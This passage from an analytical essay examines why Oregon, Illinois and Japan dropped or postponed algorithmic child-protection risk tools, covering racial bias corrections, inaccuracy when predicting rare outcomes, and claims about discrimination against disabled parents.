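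Advocates sometimes generalize too quickly from one case. *Under the Watchful Eye of All*, a law review article, describes the experiences of families like the Hackneys as "not isolated incidents", citing the high rates of child welfare involvement among disabled parents. Those rates are evidence of a wider problem for disabled parents, but it predates the scores. Ho and Burke cite a 2012 federal report that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. The Hackneys could have suffered discrimination even if nobody had deferred to a score.

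### Why agencies dropped their tools

Oregon, Illinois and Japan's national government have each dropped or postponed a child protection tool. The reported reasons did not include cost or staff deferring to the tool. This is only weak evidence that such deference was rare, because agencies seldom have the records needed to notice it.

Oregon withdrew its hotline tool because of concern about racial bias. The tool, introduced in 2018, gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. According to a 2019 Oregon DHS description, one score represented the chance of removal if the agency investigated, and the other the chance of a later investigation if it closed the report. Screeners had to confirm that they had reviewed the scores before making a decision, but the scores were advisory.

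Oregon had tried to correct for bias by setting different cut-offs for different racial and ethnic groups. Suppose a model wrongly labels 20 of every 100 safe Black children as high-risk, but only 10 of every 100 safe white children. Raising the cut-off for Black children would narrow that gap, but the model would then miss more Black children who were in danger. Oregon said its adjustments made error rates much more similar across groups with little loss of accuracy.

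The state nevertheless dropped the tool in June 2022 because of equity concerns, two months after the Associated Press investigation. That investigation focused on Allegheny County, so it didn't show that Oregon's correction had failed. Dropping the tool also left Oregon with the problem the tool was meant to address. Before the tool, a removal followed within two years for 13 percent of the reports that Oregon's screeners sent to investigation, but also for 8 percent of those they closed.

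Illinois stopped using its tool in 2017 because it was inaccurate, and the state's child welfare department declared it ineffective. The tool estimated the chance that a child would die or suffer serious injury from abuse or neglect. Coda Story reports that it gave workers large numbers of cases it wrongly rated as urgent, while children it rated low-risk were dying.

Both failures are likely when a model predicts something rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reported children will die or suffer serious injury. A model that identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will produce 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of its warnings will be right, and it will still miss 20 children. Workers who investigated every warning would have less time for other families, and after enough false alarms they might ignore the warnings. Allegheny's model predicts foster placement, which is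 much more common, so a high score is more often followed by the predicted outcome.

Japan's Children and Families Agency also halted its tool because it was inaccurate, but before caseworkers had begun to rely on it. Unseen Japan, summarising a Yomiuri Shimbun report, says the agency spent 1 billion yen (about $6.7 million) on the system, which was trained on 5,000 cases of confirmed abuse, and puts its failure rate at 62 percent. The tool was meant to help staff decide whether children in temporary custody could safely go home, but *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) describes its purpose as helping centres decide whether to remove children. In March 2025, after the tests, the agency postponed the tool and said it would instead look for ways to reduce paperwork at the centres with AI.
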